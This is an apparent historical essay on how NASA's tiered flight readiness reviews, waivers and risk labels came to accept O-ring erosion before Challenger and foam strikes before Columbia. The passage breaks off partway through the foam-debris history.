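# Flight readiness reviews and the normalization of deviance before the Challenger and Columbia losses

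## How NASA decided that a shuttle was ready to fly

The Space Shuttle was a partly reusable spacecraft that NASA flew from 1981 to 2011. Before every launch, managers from NASA and its contractors certified that the vehicle was ready in a series of flight readiness reviews, which began with the contractors and ended at NASA headquarters. Two shuttles broke up in flight, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. In both cases, managers had discussed the fault that led to the loss at earlier reviews and had approved the next launch. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later attributed the Challenger approvals to the "normalization of deviance", her term for a group repeatedly redefining a departure from expected performance as acceptable. Others have explained the approvals differently, and readers need to know how the reviews worked to judge between these explanations.

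### The two accidents and the parts that failed

A shuttle's crew rode in the orbiter, a winged craft that landed on a runway. At launch the orbiter was attached to the side of a large external tank, which fed its main engines, and one solid rocket booster was attached to each side of the tank. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, after hot gas burned through a joint in the right booster. Columbia broke up on February 1, 2003, 16 minutes before it was due to land. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) traced that loss to a piece of insulating foam that came off the tank 81.7 seconds after launch and breached the front edge of the left wing. During re-entry, superheated air entered the breach and melted the wing's aluminum structure. Each accident killed all seven crew members.

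Morton Thiokol, the contractor, packed the booster's fuel into four steel cases, which workers stacked so that the rim of one fitted into a slot in the next. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup, with asbestos-filled putty in front of them to keep off the heat. The official inquiry's report, the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), explains that the seal was designed to use the rising pressure at ignition. The pressure would push the putty toward the first O-ring and compress the air between them, and the compressed air would force the ring into the gap it had to close.

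Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings. A scorched ring was therefore an anomaly, the term for any performance outside what the design or specification predicted. Engineers distinguished erosion, in which gas burned away part of a ring, from blow-by, in which gas leaked past a ring that had not sealed.

The tank held liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, and a layer of foam kept ice from forming on its cold metal. Two struts, called the bipod, joined the tank to the forward part of the orbiter. Workers shaped wedges of foam, called bipod ramps, by hand over the struts' fittings. Because the orbiter flew beside the tank instead of on top of it, foam that came loose during the climb could hit the orbiter's heat shield, which was made of brittle tiles and, along the front of the wings, panels of reinforced carbon. NASA had not designed the shield to withstand such impacts.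 Its specification required a tank that shed no dangerous debris, so lost foam was an anomaly too.

### From the contractor to headquarters

NASA numbered its levels of shuttle management from the top. Level I was headquarters in Washington, where Jesse Moore, the Associate Administrator for Space Flight, was responsible for policy and budget in January 1986. Arnold Aldrich ran Level II, the program office at the Johnson Space Center in Houston, which had to make the separate parts work as one vehicle. Level III consisted of project offices at the NASA centers, and Level IV consisted of the contractors. Moore told the Rogers Commission that Johnson was responsible for the orbiter, the Kennedy Space Center in Florida for the launch facilities, and the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama for the main engines, the tank and the boosters.

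Challenger's last mission, which NASA called 51-L, went through the normal review process. On December 13, 1985, Moore sent a message scheduling the Level I review for January 15. The paperwork then started at the lowest level, where each contractor had to certify in writing that its hardware was fit to fly. Joseph Kilminster signed for Thiokol's booster motors on January 9.

Marshall put its contractors' work through several boards before anyone in Houston or Washington saw it. According to a NASA chart, someone at least one level above the contractor's project manager had to chair the contractor's internal review. The Marshall manager for that piece of hardware (for the boosters, Lawrence Mulloy) chaired the next board, which included senior people from engineering, reliability, safety and the contractor. The manager of all Marshall's shuttle projects led the board above that, and its members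 had to attend every later review up to Level I. The last Marshall board was the center director's. For 51-L, these three boards met on January 3, 8 and 13. The previous shuttle did not lift off until January 12, so all three met before anyone could inspect its boosters.

Each project then endorsed a Certification of Flight Readiness to Aldrich at Level II. The certificate stated that the project had satisfactorily completed manufacture, assembly, test and checkout, and it included the contractors' assurance that design and performance were up to standard. Moore presided over the Level I meeting. Aldrich, the center directors, the project managers, NASA's chief engineer and senior contractor representatives also attended. Kilminster and Mulloy signed the booster endorsement that day. On January 23 Moore issued a directive declaring 51-L ready to fly once some remaining work was finished.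 NASA's documents differ on how long before a launch the Level I review was normally held, giving one week, ten days and two weeks.

NASA's manuals set four objectives for the review at the level of Marshall's shuttle projects, and one of them was to give the reviewers enough information for an "independent judgment" of readiness. How much information was enough is harder to say. A briefing chart that NASA showed the Rogers Commission lists what managers presented at Level I:

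- significant changes to the vehicle since the last mission
- significant problems resolved since the last review, and significant anomalies from the previous flight
- open items and constraints still to be settled
- waivers that were new since the last flight

Flight readiness reviews dealt with nearly nothing but changes since the previous flight. A NASA team that examined the process for the Rogers Commission called this the "delta" approach and found two weaknesses. A review of changes might never reveal that engineers had misunderstood a part from the beginning, and a recurring anomaly tended to seem less important with each report.

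The reviews also became less detailed at each higher level. In February 1985 the booster project presented one set of O-ring damage to successive boards. The charts reprinted by the Rogers Commission include 26 from the booster board, 18 from the shuttle projects board four days later, and two from Level I. Some loss of detail is unavoidable when one meeting has to cover an entire spacecraft, but it meant that headquarters depended on Marshall's summary to judge a booster problem, and the summary for 51-L left out the O-ring problem. The Rogers Commission found no mention of trouble with the O-rings in the several inches of paper produced by the full chain of reviews. Moore and Aldrich did not know that the joint was under a formal launch constraint, or that Mulloy had waived it for six flights in a row.

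### The last two days

A Mission Management Team took over responsibility 48 hours before launch and kept it until the crew had left the orbiter after landing. The team stayed on call and advised Moore and Aldrich. At its L-1 (launch minus one day) meeting, managers closed any actions left over from the review, discussed new or continuing anomalies and heard the weather forecast, and the Associate Administrator signed off. For 51-L, this meeting took place on January 25, and no one raised any technical issues. The launch was then postponed to January 28, and the team met again on January 27 to consider the cold, discussing frozen drains and water pipes on the launch pad. The leaders asked everyone to call if a problem arose.

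That evening, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching in such low temperatures, and what followed shows how much depended on the manager at each boundary between levels. Stanley Reinartz, who headed Marshall's shuttle projects, testified to the Rogers Commission that Thiokol's managers had finally recommended launch and that he regarded the matter as settled within Level III. He did not tell Aldrich about it. He and Mulloy did speak to Aldrich that night about rough seas that might cause NASA to lose the boosters' parachutes, because they saw a direct duty to inform Level II of that risk. At about five the next morning, they told William Lucas, Marshall's director, about the O-ring discussion. Lucas supervised Reinartz and had heard the center's review, but he was outside the chain that decided on launch, and General Donald Kutyna, a commission member, compared telling him to reporting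 a fire to the mayor.

The process described so far was in place in January 1986. Afterwards NASA moved the program's director from Houston to headquarters and appointed a new associate administrator for safety, who could appeal to the head of the agency. The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) describes the revised system as of September 1987. NASA was still using the tiered review, the signed certificate and the Mission Management Team when Columbia flew in 2003, and kept all three after that accident. Kohut and Cohen's *Getting to "Yes"* (2013) describes a review from the later period, in which the teams gather in one room, report on their own areas and finish by declaring "go" or "no-go".

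### NASA's vocabulary of risk

Engineers listed the ways each piece of hardware could fail and the worst result that could follow, which determined the part's criticality. Criticality 1 meant that the part's failure could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew. Criticality 1R, with R for "redundant", meant that the danger was the same but a backup existed. Criticality 2 and 2R covered the loss of the mission, and 3 covered everything else. Parts in every class except 3 went on a Critical Items List.

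A 1977 rule required nearly every system on the shuttle to be at least "fail-safe", meaning that the mission could still end safely after one failure in the system. A Criticality 1 part broke this rule by definition, so it could fly only with a waiver, a signed permission to fly without meeting a requirement. In December 1982, NASA decided that it could not count on the second O-ring in the booster joint and moved the joint from Criticality 1R to Criticality 1. The joint then needed a waiver, which Level I approved the following March. The rule exempted the main structure, the pressure vessels and the heat shield, so the part of the heat shield that failed on Columbia did not need a waiver for its lack of a backup.

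To obtain a waiver, a project wrote a "retention rationale", which used the part's design, tests, inspections and history to argue that NASA could safely keep it. This was a type of flight rationale, a written argument that it is safe to fly despite a known problem. A National Research Council committee that examined the process in 1987 judged the waiver decisions subjective and found that the rationales leaned toward proving a design safe, sometimes despite significant contrary evidence. No independent reviewer checked the rationales in detail. NASA's instructions also treated every Criticality 1 and 1R item alike, however unlikely its failure, so senior managers had to divide their attention among too many items. NASA also waived an average of two limits per launch that were supposed to stop the countdown.

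Other labels applied to particular problems and hazards. Their wording changed over the years, so the table gives the period for each definition.

| Label | Meaning | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Launch constraint | An open problem that managers had to resolve, or answer with a sufficient rationale, before flight | Challenger |
| Within experience base | An anomaly that resembled earlier ones, and that managers therefore treated as understood | Challenger |
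| Accepted risk | A hazard that NASA could not feasibly eliminate or control | 1987 |
| Accepted risk | A hazard that NASA judged to be understood, impossible to remove completely, and tolerable | Columbia |
| In-flight anomaly | A problem that a project had to resolve, or show to be no threat, before the next launch | Columbia |
| Not a safety-of-flight issue | A problem that NASA judged to be understood and no threat to crew or vehicle | Columbia |
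| In-family | A problem that NASA had met before, analyzed and understood | Columbia |

Several of these definitions use the word "understood" without specifying how much evidence understanding requires. An engineer could use it to mean that the cause was known and the damage had a proven limit, or little more than that the same thing had happened before and the shuttle had returned safely.

### How a fault could leave the agenda

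Suppose, for example, that technicians inspect an orbiter after landing and find a hairline crack in the latch of a small outer door. The drawings allow no cracks. If the latch broke during ascent, the door could tear off and wreck the tail, so the latch is labeled Criticality 1. Someone has to deal with the crack before the next flight.

The engineers may stop the cracking by designing, testing and installing a thicker latch. They then report the change to the vehicle at the next review and have nothing more to report about the problem after that.

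Because a redesign might take a year, the project may ask for a waiver instead. If latches are cracking, for example, the contractor reports that cracked latches held three times the flight load in a test, and managers at each level sign the waiver. Managers at the next review hear about the waiver because it is new. At the review after that, they hear only about newer waivers, even though the latches are still cracking.

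Safety staff could also conclude that no feasible measure would prevent the cracks, and Levels III and II could approve the hazard as an accepted risk. NASA then included the hazard in the safety assessment it prepared for each mission. The National Research Council notes that this document also served to "baseline" hazards, that is, to set the level that would count as normal on future flights, such as a crack of the usual length.

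The project can instead close the problem on paper without fixing the latch. A manager orders a study of the cause but rules that the launch need not wait for the answer. When the next orbiter comes back with a similar crack, the project reports it in one line as within the experience base, though nobody yet knows why the latch cracks. The booster charts that the Rogers Commission reprinted from 1984 and 1985 contain real entries of this kind: an action marked "Outside the Flight Readiness Review", O-ring items marked "closed", and damage described as an "acceptable risk" or "within experience base".

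## How the reviews came to accept damaged O-rings, 1981–1986

In 1977, four years before the first shuttle flight, Thiokol filled a booster case with water and raised the pressure to about one and a half times that of a burning motor. The company mainly wanted to know whether the steel would hold, and it did. Engineers had also attached instruments to one of the joints. Thiokol had calculated that pressure would squeeze the joint's rim and slot together around the O-rings, but the readings showed that the two parts bent away from each other, opening a gap of up to 0.052 inch at the first ring. Engineers called this movement joint rotation.

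According to *An Accident Rooted in History*, a chapter of the Rogers Commission's report on the Challenger accident, Thiokol did not think joint rotation would cause significant problems and scheduled no further tests to check. Engineers at Marshall disagreed. In October 1977 one of them, Leon Ray, called leaving the design alone "unacceptable" and recommended a redesign as the best long-term fix. Ray then drafted two memos, signed by John Miller, the head of Marshall's solid motor branch. The first, in January 1978, called shims (thin metal strips that tighten the joint) "mandatory" to prevent hot gas leaks and a catastrophic failure. The second, a year later, added that rotation could pull the metal completely away from the second O-ring. The commission found no reply to Miller from the chief engineer who received the memos.

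Ray also took the test data to two O-ring manufacturers in February 1979. Staff at one told him the gap was larger than any in their experience and that NASA should consider a different type of seal. No record shows that anyone told Thiokol about these visits, and the company apparently never received Miller's memos either. NASA and Thiokol were still arguing about how far the joint opened in August 1985, when they agreed to devise a "referee" test, which they had not finished when Challenger was lost.

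In 1980 a NASA committee assessing whether the shuttle was fit to fly asked for full-scale tests of the joint, including motor firings with the propellant at 40 to 90°F. The program office replied that larger O-rings and thicker shims had made the margins adequate, and that the tests already done or planned were sufficient. That November, NASA listed the joint as Criticality 1R, the class for parts with a backup. But according to the entry, the second ring lost its compression at about 40 percent of maximum pressure, and nobody knew whether it would seal again if the first ring failed after that. When investigators showed Aldrich this text after the accident, he said he would call it Criticality 1.

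### The first eroded ring and the 1983 waiver

Three field joints connected the four cases of each booster. Each field joint had two O-rings, as did the joint between the nozzle and the motor. After the second shuttle flight, STS-2, in November 1981, inspectors found that hot gas had burned 0.053 inch into the first O-ring of a field joint. No field-joint O-ring eroded more deeply until Challenger's last flight.

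Nobody raised the damage at any of the reviews for STS-3, and Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system, even though the eroded ring belonged to a Criticality 1R joint. The Presidential Commission's *Flight Readiness Review Treatment of O-ring Problems*, an appendix to the same report, points out that presenters at those reviews did discuss other anomalies, which they described as not being Criticality 1 or 2 failures.

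New tests in May 1982 finally persuaded Marshall's managers that Ray had been right about the second ring, and in December they reclassified the joint as Criticality 1. To keep flying it, they needed a retention rationale for a joint with only one dependable seal. Howard McIntosh, a Thiokol engineer, wrote one, citing pressure tests, ground firings and the record of the Titan III, an Air Force rocket that used a single O-ring in a similar joint. The comparison with Titan was weaker than it looked, because the insulation of Titan's adjoining cases pressed tightly together and let little gas reach the ring, while the shuttle's rings had only putty in front of them.

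McIntosh also cited a new measurement that he wrote indicated the joint would not open far enough to unseat the second ring. Part of the waiver's justification for flying without a backup was therefore that the backup still worked. McIntosh told investigators that he had thought the joint already deserved its R rating. Glynn Lunney, who then ran Level II, testified that he approved the waiver expecting two working seals unless the dimensions of the parts combined in the worst possible way. Mulloy believed the same. Neither the Critical Items List nor the waiver included this qualification, so anyone reading them would have learned that the joint had one seal, while the managers who signed them were counting on two in nearly every case.

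Few people handled the waiver. Mulloy chaired the Marshall board that approved the change on January 21, 1983. Lunney then obtained written agreement from some offices at Johnson, spoke to Mulloy by telephone and approved the change without convening the program's requirements board, according to the Presidential Commission's *Supporting Charts and Documents Referred to During The Commission Investigation and Report*. Michael Weeks signed for headquarters on March 28, a week before STS-6 flew. Aldrich and a colleague told investigators that NASA approved the waiver so that STS-6 could fly, which Weeks denied. Weeks said people in the program regarded the boosters as one of the least worrisome parts of the shuttle. At the Level I review for STS-6 on March 17, eleven days before Weeks signed, Mulloy had said that the criticality change was not an open item.

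### The flight record

Of the 24 missions before Challenger's last, 12 returned with at least one eroded O-ring. The boosters from another, STS-4, sank before anyone could inspect them. After STS-9, NASA replaced its sequential flight numbers with a code. The Rogers Commission explains that in 41-B, the 4 stands for fiscal year 1984, the 1 for a launch from Kennedy, and the B for the second mission scheduled that year.

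The table gives the deepest erosion in each type of joint, in inches, and refers to the first ring unless it says otherwise.

| Flight | Damage | What later reviewers heard | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2, Nov. 1981 | Field 0.053 | Nothing | None |
| 41-B, Feb. 1984 | Field 0.040, nozzle 0.039 | A "technical issue", with a predicted limit on erosion | "Acceptable" |
| 41-C, Apr. 1984 | Nozzle 0.034 | A discussion at the first Marshall board, nothing at Level I | None at Level I |
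| 41-D, Aug. 1984 | Field 0.028, nozzle 0.046, first blow-by | A short report up to Level I | "Allowable" |
| 51-C, Jan. 1985 | Field 0.038, blow-by in four joints, one second ring heated | A long analysis at Marshall, a summary without temperature at Level I | "Acceptable risk" |
| 51-D, Apr. 1985 | Nozzle 0.068 | Nothing | None |
| 51-B, Apr. 1985 | Nozzle 0.171, second ring 0.032 | An analysis up to Level I, with a new leak check as the cure | "Closed" |
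| 51-G, June 1985 | Nozzle 0.023, blow-by | Nothing | None |
| 51-I, Aug. 1985 | Nozzle 0.064 | One line | "Within experience base" |
| 61-A, Oct. 1985 | Nozzle 0.075, blow-by in two field joints | One line on the nozzle | "Within previously accepted experience" |
| 61-B, Nov. 1985 | Nozzle 0.039, blow-by | A report at Marshall; "No 61-B flight anomalies" at Level I | None at Level I |
| 61-C, Jan. 1986 | Field 0.004, nozzle 0.011, blow-by | "No 61-C Flight Anomalies" | None |

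### "Acceptable" and "allowable" erosion

Thiokol filed a problem report after 41-B, and on March 2, 1984, it presented O-ring erosion to a Marshall board as a technical issue. This was the first mention at a flight readiness review of the damage from STS-2, which had flown more than two years earlier. Six days later, at the shuttle projects board, erosion was described as "acceptable".

The argument for accepting O-ring erosion relied on the explanation that hot gas broke through the putty at a small hole and struck one spot on the ring as a narrow jet. Thiokol calculated that such a jet could remove at most 0.090 inch of rubber. In a laboratory test, a ring with a simulated erosion depth of 0.095 inch had sealed at 3,000 pounds per square inch, about three times the pressure in the motor. By this reasoning, the joint would hold even with the worst possible erosion. Marshall's problem record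 accordingly stated that no remedial action was required and that the erosion was not a constraint on future launches.

The calculated maximum erosion was 0.090 inch, and a ring had sealed in a test with 0.095 inch missing, which left a margin of about 5 percent. If the calculation had been 10 percent too low, the true maximum would have been 0.099 inch, and the test would not have shown whether a ring could seal at that depth. The rings turned out to tolerate more than the tested depth. Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that rings had sealed with 0.125 inch missing, about two and a half times the deepest erosion seen in a field joint. Alton Keel, questioning him for the commission, replied that Mulloy's own briefings had used 0.090 and 0.095. Mulloy's ratio used the deepest erosion so far, but the reviews had approved flights on the basis of the calculated maximum, and he agreed that the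 margin by that measure had been about 5 percent.

A larger weakness was that the 0.090-inch limit applied only to a ring that had already sealed when the jet struck it. If the ring had not yet seated, gas would flow around its edge and remove rubber much faster.

Some engineers had doubts at the time. Keith Coates of Marshall complained in February 1984 that Thiokol had not shown how well a damaged ring would seal. He also noted that Ray disputed Thiokol's figures for joint rotation. George Morefield, chief engineer at the contractor United Space Boosters, wrote to Mulloy the day after the March 8 board to warn that if gas burned through the first ring, it would strike the second in the same way, through a single opening. He thought the shuttle's joint was more likely to fail than Titan's and asked for a panel to study the putty.

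Level I nevertheless approved 41-C, accepting "the possibility of some O-ring erosion". (The commission's chapter dates this review March 30, 1984, and its appendix dates it March 27.) Headquarters also ordered a formal review of how the joints were sealed but did not require an answer before launch, and 41-C flew on April 6. A week later Lawrence Wear, who managed the booster motor at Marshall, asked Thiokol to find out what caused the erosion and whether it was acceptable, although NASA had already called it acceptable before the launch. Thiokol sent a plan of work in May, but Marshall did not submit a final answer until August 1985, after eight more flights.

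Thiokol prepared charts on the eroded nozzle ring from 41-C for the Marshall center director's board, but nobody presented them, and Level I was not told about the erosion. After 41-D, inspectors found soot behind the first ring of a nozzle joint, the first sign in flight that gas had leaked past a ring. The erosion limit of 0.090 inch assumed that the ring had sealed, so the soot should have cast doubt on the limit. At the next reviews, Mulloy instead introduced the term "allowable" erosion. Engineers normally use "allowable" to mean a limit built into the design, but the design of this joint had allowed for no erosion.

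### The coldest flight before Challenger's last

The next two flights had no erosion. 51-C lifted off on January 24, 1985, with its O-rings at a calculated 53°F, the lowest temperature so far. Gas leaked past the first ring in four joints, and for the first time heat reached a second ring. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, testified that the grease between the rings was as black as coal and that this worried him far more than any earlier blow-by.

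On January 31 Mulloy sent an urgent message asking for every earlier case of erosion or blow-by, the rationale for accepting it, and an explanation of what would limit the flow of gas past the first ring. Thiokol responded on February 8 with its most detailed analysis yet, in which it named temperature as a factor for the first time in a flight readiness review. It said that cold had made blow-by more likely and that the next flight could behave the same way. Thiokol concluded that the condition is "not desirable but is acceptable". That conclusion relied partly on the second ring, which Thiokol's charts still described as a redundant seal two years after NASA had stopped counting on it.

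On February 12, Mulloy and Thiokol gave the shuttle projects board an 18-page version that still included the remark about cold in its conclusions. By the Level I review on February 21, the material had shrunk to one chart according to the commission's chapter, or two according to its appendix. Neither the chapter nor the appendix mentions any warning about temperature at Level I. Mulloy presented the damage as an acceptable risk, arguing that the gas acted only briefly and the joint had redundancy, and he cited the 41-C review as support. Anyone at headquarters who checked that review would have found the approval from the previous spring and the question about the joints that Thiokol had still not fully answered.

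Problems with its payload kept 51-E, the mission under review, from ever flying. The reviews for its replacement, 51-D, did not discuss the damage on 51-C again. NASA was now flying so often that the rings from one mission could still be sealed inside a booster when managers approved the next. The reviews for 51-B began before 51-D had lifted off, and the commission found no mention of 51-D's eroded rings in any later review.

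### A failed ring and a launch constraint

51-B flew on April 29, 1985, but workers in Utah did not take its left nozzle joint apart until June 25. By then, 51-G had flown. Gas had eroded 0.171 inch of the first O-ring in the joint, which had apparently never sealed. The second O-ring had held, although it had eroded by 0.032 inch.

The erosion of the first ring was nearly twice the "maximum possible" 0.090 inch, and almost two and a half times a revised prediction of 0.070 inch. It was also deeper than 0.125 inch, the depth of cut at which Mulloy said a ring could still seal. Mulloy later explained that the prediction had assumed the ring would seal, and this one had not. He was right, but this meant the figure used to justify earlier flights had never accounted for a ring failing to seal, which was the more dangerous way for the joint to fail.

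Mulloy reported the damage to Marshall's center director two days after the discovery and to Level I on July 2. At the Level I briefing, he attributed it to a faulty leak check. Technicians tested each joint by pumping gas between the two rings, and at 100 pounds per square inch the putty could hold the pressure and hide a first ring that was not sealing. Raising the pressure to 200 would break through the putty and expose a bad ring, but NASA and Thiokol knew that it would also leave more holes in the putty for hot gas to pass through. Mulloy listed the problem as "closed" and, for the first time, offered a rationale for accepting erosion of the second ring. He did not mention at the July 2 briefing that the erosion had far exceeded the prediction.

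Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, asked Mulloy why this had not made him doubt the similar analysis for the field joints. He answered that technicians already checked those joints at 200 pounds, so any ring that passed could seal. His answer covered defective or badly installed rings, but not a sound ring that moved too slowly on launch day, a possibility that Thiokol's tests of cold rubber had raised that June.

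Marshall also placed a launch constraint on the problem in July. Under the center's written definition, a rationale could replace a solution only if it showed that the problem would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy told the commission that a constraint meant checking at each review whether the latest damage was within the experience base and whether earlier reasons for accepting it still applied. This interpretation was less demanding, because a project could satisfy it even if it expected another O-ring to erode.

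Mulloy's six waivers covered the flights from 51-F to 61-C. The commission found no mention of the constraint or its waivers in the review briefings, even though NASA's rules required constraints to be reported to Level II. Thiokol's witnesses said they had not known about the constraint, but the company's letters cited the number of the report that contained it. Marshall did not place a similar constraint on its problem report for the field joints, whose second seal was less dependable.

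On August 19, 1985, in a briefing outside the flight readiness process, Thiokol and Marshall gave headquarters a detailed history of the erosion. They listed the lack of a good second seal in the field joint as the most critical concern and recommended reducing joint rotation as soon as possible. They also recommended continuing to fly, as long as every joint passed the 200-pound leak check, was free of contamination and met the requirements for O-ring squeeze. Aldrich's office at Level II was not involved. After the briefing, Mulloy asked headquarters to close the action item left over from 41-C.

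### From "within experience base" to "no anomalies"

Mission 51-I returned with a nozzle O-ring eroded to a depth of 0.064 inch. Managers preparing the next flight saw a single line describing the damage as "within experience base". On 61-A, a nozzle O-ring lost 0.075 inch, more than the revised maximum of 0.070 inch but far less than the 0.171 inch lost on 51-B. Once 51-B counted as part of the experience base, almost any later damage could fall within it.

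61-A also had blow-by in two field joints. The gas did not damage the rings there, but this was the first O-ring anomaly in a field joint since the cold flight in January. The commission's chapter and appendix differ on how much of this reached headquarters. According to the chapter, none of it came up at the next Level I review, but the appendix quotes Mulloy telling that review about the nozzle erosion and describing it as within "previously accepted experience". Neither account has him mentioning the field joints at that review.

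Aldrich should have had another source of information, because every project had to log flight anomalies and submit them to Level II for formal closure. He testified in the Presidential Commission's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* that he searched those records after the accident and found that the booster project had not treated O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it had no anomaly reports to carry from one flight to the next.

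After 61-B, presenters reported eroded rings in both nozzle joints to Mulloy's board at Marshall on December 2. Nine days later, Level I heard that there had been no flight anomalies. On January 15, 1986, at the Level I review for Challenger's last mission, Mulloy said the same about 61-C, which had lifted off only three days earlier, and added that there were no major problems or issues. The previous October, four days after the launch of 51-J, presenters at Marshall had written "TBD" ("to be determined") in place of a list of anomalies. When inspectors later examined the boosters from 61-C, they found an eroded ring in a nozzle joint and another in a field joint.

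### Closing the problem on paper

While these reviews were taking place, Marshall's staff were removing the O-ring problem from their tracking system. During a monthly telephone conference in December 1985, they asked Thiokol to close old problems, particularly those open for six months or more. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, understood that the request came from Marshall's director of engineering. Russell knew that closing a problem normally required correcting it and verifying that the correction worked. On December 6 he nevertheless supplied 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problems, including tests that Thiokol had not yet run. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's motor project director, forwarded the request to close them on December 10 and noted that a full solution was still some time away.

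When the commission's chairman, William Rogers, asked Russell why he would close a problem that he was still trying to fix, Russell replied, "Because I was asked to do it."

Marshall's staff recorded on December 18 that they had received the contractor's closure, and on January 23, five days before the launch, that the problem was "considered closed". Mulloy and Wear testified that both entries were errors and that they had rejected Thiokol's request. Mulloy said the constraint did not come up at the reviews for Challenger's last flight because of these entries. Normally, a quality representative would have alerted the board to any open problem, but the system listed this one as closed.

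Mulloy's explanation does not fit the dates very well. The last of those reviews was on January 15, eight days before the entry that declared the problem closed, so his explanation works only if the quality staff had already treated the December entry as a closure. It also cannot explain why the constraint was missing from the briefings for earlier flights, when the problem was still open in the system.

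### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of January 27, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at the launch pad might drop to 18°F overnight. McDonald, who was at Kennedy, asked them to recommend a minimum launch temperature and told them it should be an engineering decision. After a preliminary call, a teleconference between Utah, Marshall and Kennedy began at about 8:45 p.m. Eastern time.

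Boisjoly argued that cold would harden the rings and thicken the grease around them. The first ring would then seat later, perhaps too late for the second to take over if the first leaked. When others on the call asked him to quantify the danger, he said he could not. One participant pointed out that 61-A had blow-by at 75°F. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, then presented the company's recommendation not to launch below 53°F, the temperature of 51-C. When Mulloy asked for his view, Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch either.

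Mulloy disagreed, saying that nothing in Thiokol's data changed the 1982 rationale for flying with one seal. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues, and Thiokol left the line for about half an hour.

During the break, Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, continued to argue against launching until they concluded nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior Thiokol executive present, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and one other manager then decided to recommend the launch. They reasoned that a ring could lose three times as much rubber as in the previous worst case and still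 seal, and that the second ring would be in position if the first did not seal.

The safety factor of three depended on which flight counted as the worst. The deepest cut with which a ring had sealed was 0.125 inch. That is a little over three times the 0.038 inch lost on 51-C, but only about 2.4 times the 0.053 inch lost on STS-2, the deepest erosion in any field joint. The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the commission's report, objected to using a safety factor here at all, because the damage varied from flight to flight for reasons nobody understood. A shallow burn on one flight therefore did not rule out a deeper one on the next.

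Thiokol returned to the line at about 11 p.m. Kilminster said the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and he recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. During the break, McDonald had urged the NASA managers at Kennedy not to launch. He tried again after the call but did not persuade them. Kilminster signed the recommendation and faxed it to Marshall and Kennedy at about 11:45. Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its motor was ready to fly, but that night he and his colleagues had found themselves trying to prove it would fail, and they could not. Challenger lifted off the next morning with its field joints at a calculated 31°F, 22 degrees below the limit Lund had first proposed.

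## How the reviews came to accept foam strikes, 1981–2003

NASA had two requirements limiting debris from the external tank. The first prohibited any ice or other debris that would endanger the crew or vehicle, or that would "adversely impact turnaround operations", the work of preparing an orbiter for its next launch. The second prohibited all debris from the critical part of the tank, except material that normally wore away in the heat of the climb. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), designers assumed that only tiny pieces would hit the orbiter, so they built its heat shield to withstand impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds. A cubic inch of foam has that much energy at about 11 miles an hour, and the piece that hit Columbia in 2003 had more than two million times as much.

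No mission met the debris requirements. Technicians replaced more than 300 tiles after the first flight in April 1981, and engineers said they would have had trouble clearing Columbia to fly had they known how much debris to expect. Over the life of the program, orbiters returned with an average of 143 hits on their tiles, most of them probably from foam. Managers discussed the problem openly. In 1986 Arnold Aldrich told the Rogers Commission about pieces of debris up to a foot long hitting an orbiter's underside, and used the episode to illustrate how well the program managed risk.

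The table lists the main debris events before Columbia's last flight.

| Flight | What happened | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| STS-7, June 1983 | Left bipod ramp lost a piece 19 by 12 inches | Closed the anomaly after repairing tiles |
| STS-27R, Dec. 1988 | 707 hits, one tile missing | Changed the material on the booster's nose cap |
| STS-32R, Jan. 1990 | Five patches of foam missing, one reaching into the left ramp | Made vent holes in the foam |
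| STS-35, Dec. 1990 | About ten patches missing | "Not a safety-of-flight concern" |
| STS-42, Jan. 1992 | Two patches missing, 159 hits | Launched the next flight with the anomaly open |
| STS-45, Mar. 1992 | Two gouges in the right wing's carbon edge | "Most likely orbital debris" |
| STS-50, June 1992 | Left ramp lost a piece 26 by 10 inches | Two offices applied different labels |
| STS-52, Oct. 1992 | Left ramp lost a corner 8 by 4 inches | Did not notice until 2003 |
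| STS-56, Apr. 1993 | Large area of tile damage | "In-family" |
| STS-62, Mar. 1994 | Left ramp lost a piece 1 by 3 inches | Did not notice until 2003 |
| STS-87, Nov. 1997 | 308 hits, 109 of them over an inch | Closed the anomaly after ten more missions |
| STS-112, Oct. 2002 | Left ramp lost a piece 4 by 5 by 12 inches | Assigned no in-flight anomaly |

### From danger to "turnaround" issue

After STS-7, NASA logged the loss of foam from a ramp on the external tank as an in-flight anomaly. At the next flight readiness review, the orbiter project reported that technicians had repaired the tiles, and NASA closed the anomaly. Neither the review documents nor the signed certificate mentioned correcting the foam. A different project, at Marshall, was responsible for the tank.

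STS-27R was a near miss that showed how dangerous a debris strike could be, although the debris was insulation from a booster's nose cap, not foam from the tank. On the second day, Mission Control asked the crew to inspect Atlantis with a camera on its robotic arm. The commander, Hoot Gibson, later said the orbiter looked as if it had been "blasted by a shotgun". One tile had come off completely. A thick aluminum plate for an antenna happened to lie beneath the gap, and Gibson told the board that without it the heat might have burned through. NASA closed the problem by using a better material on the nose cap. Its investigators had also recommended looking for design changes to eliminate sources of debris or limit the damage, but NASA did little to harden the heat shield against foam.

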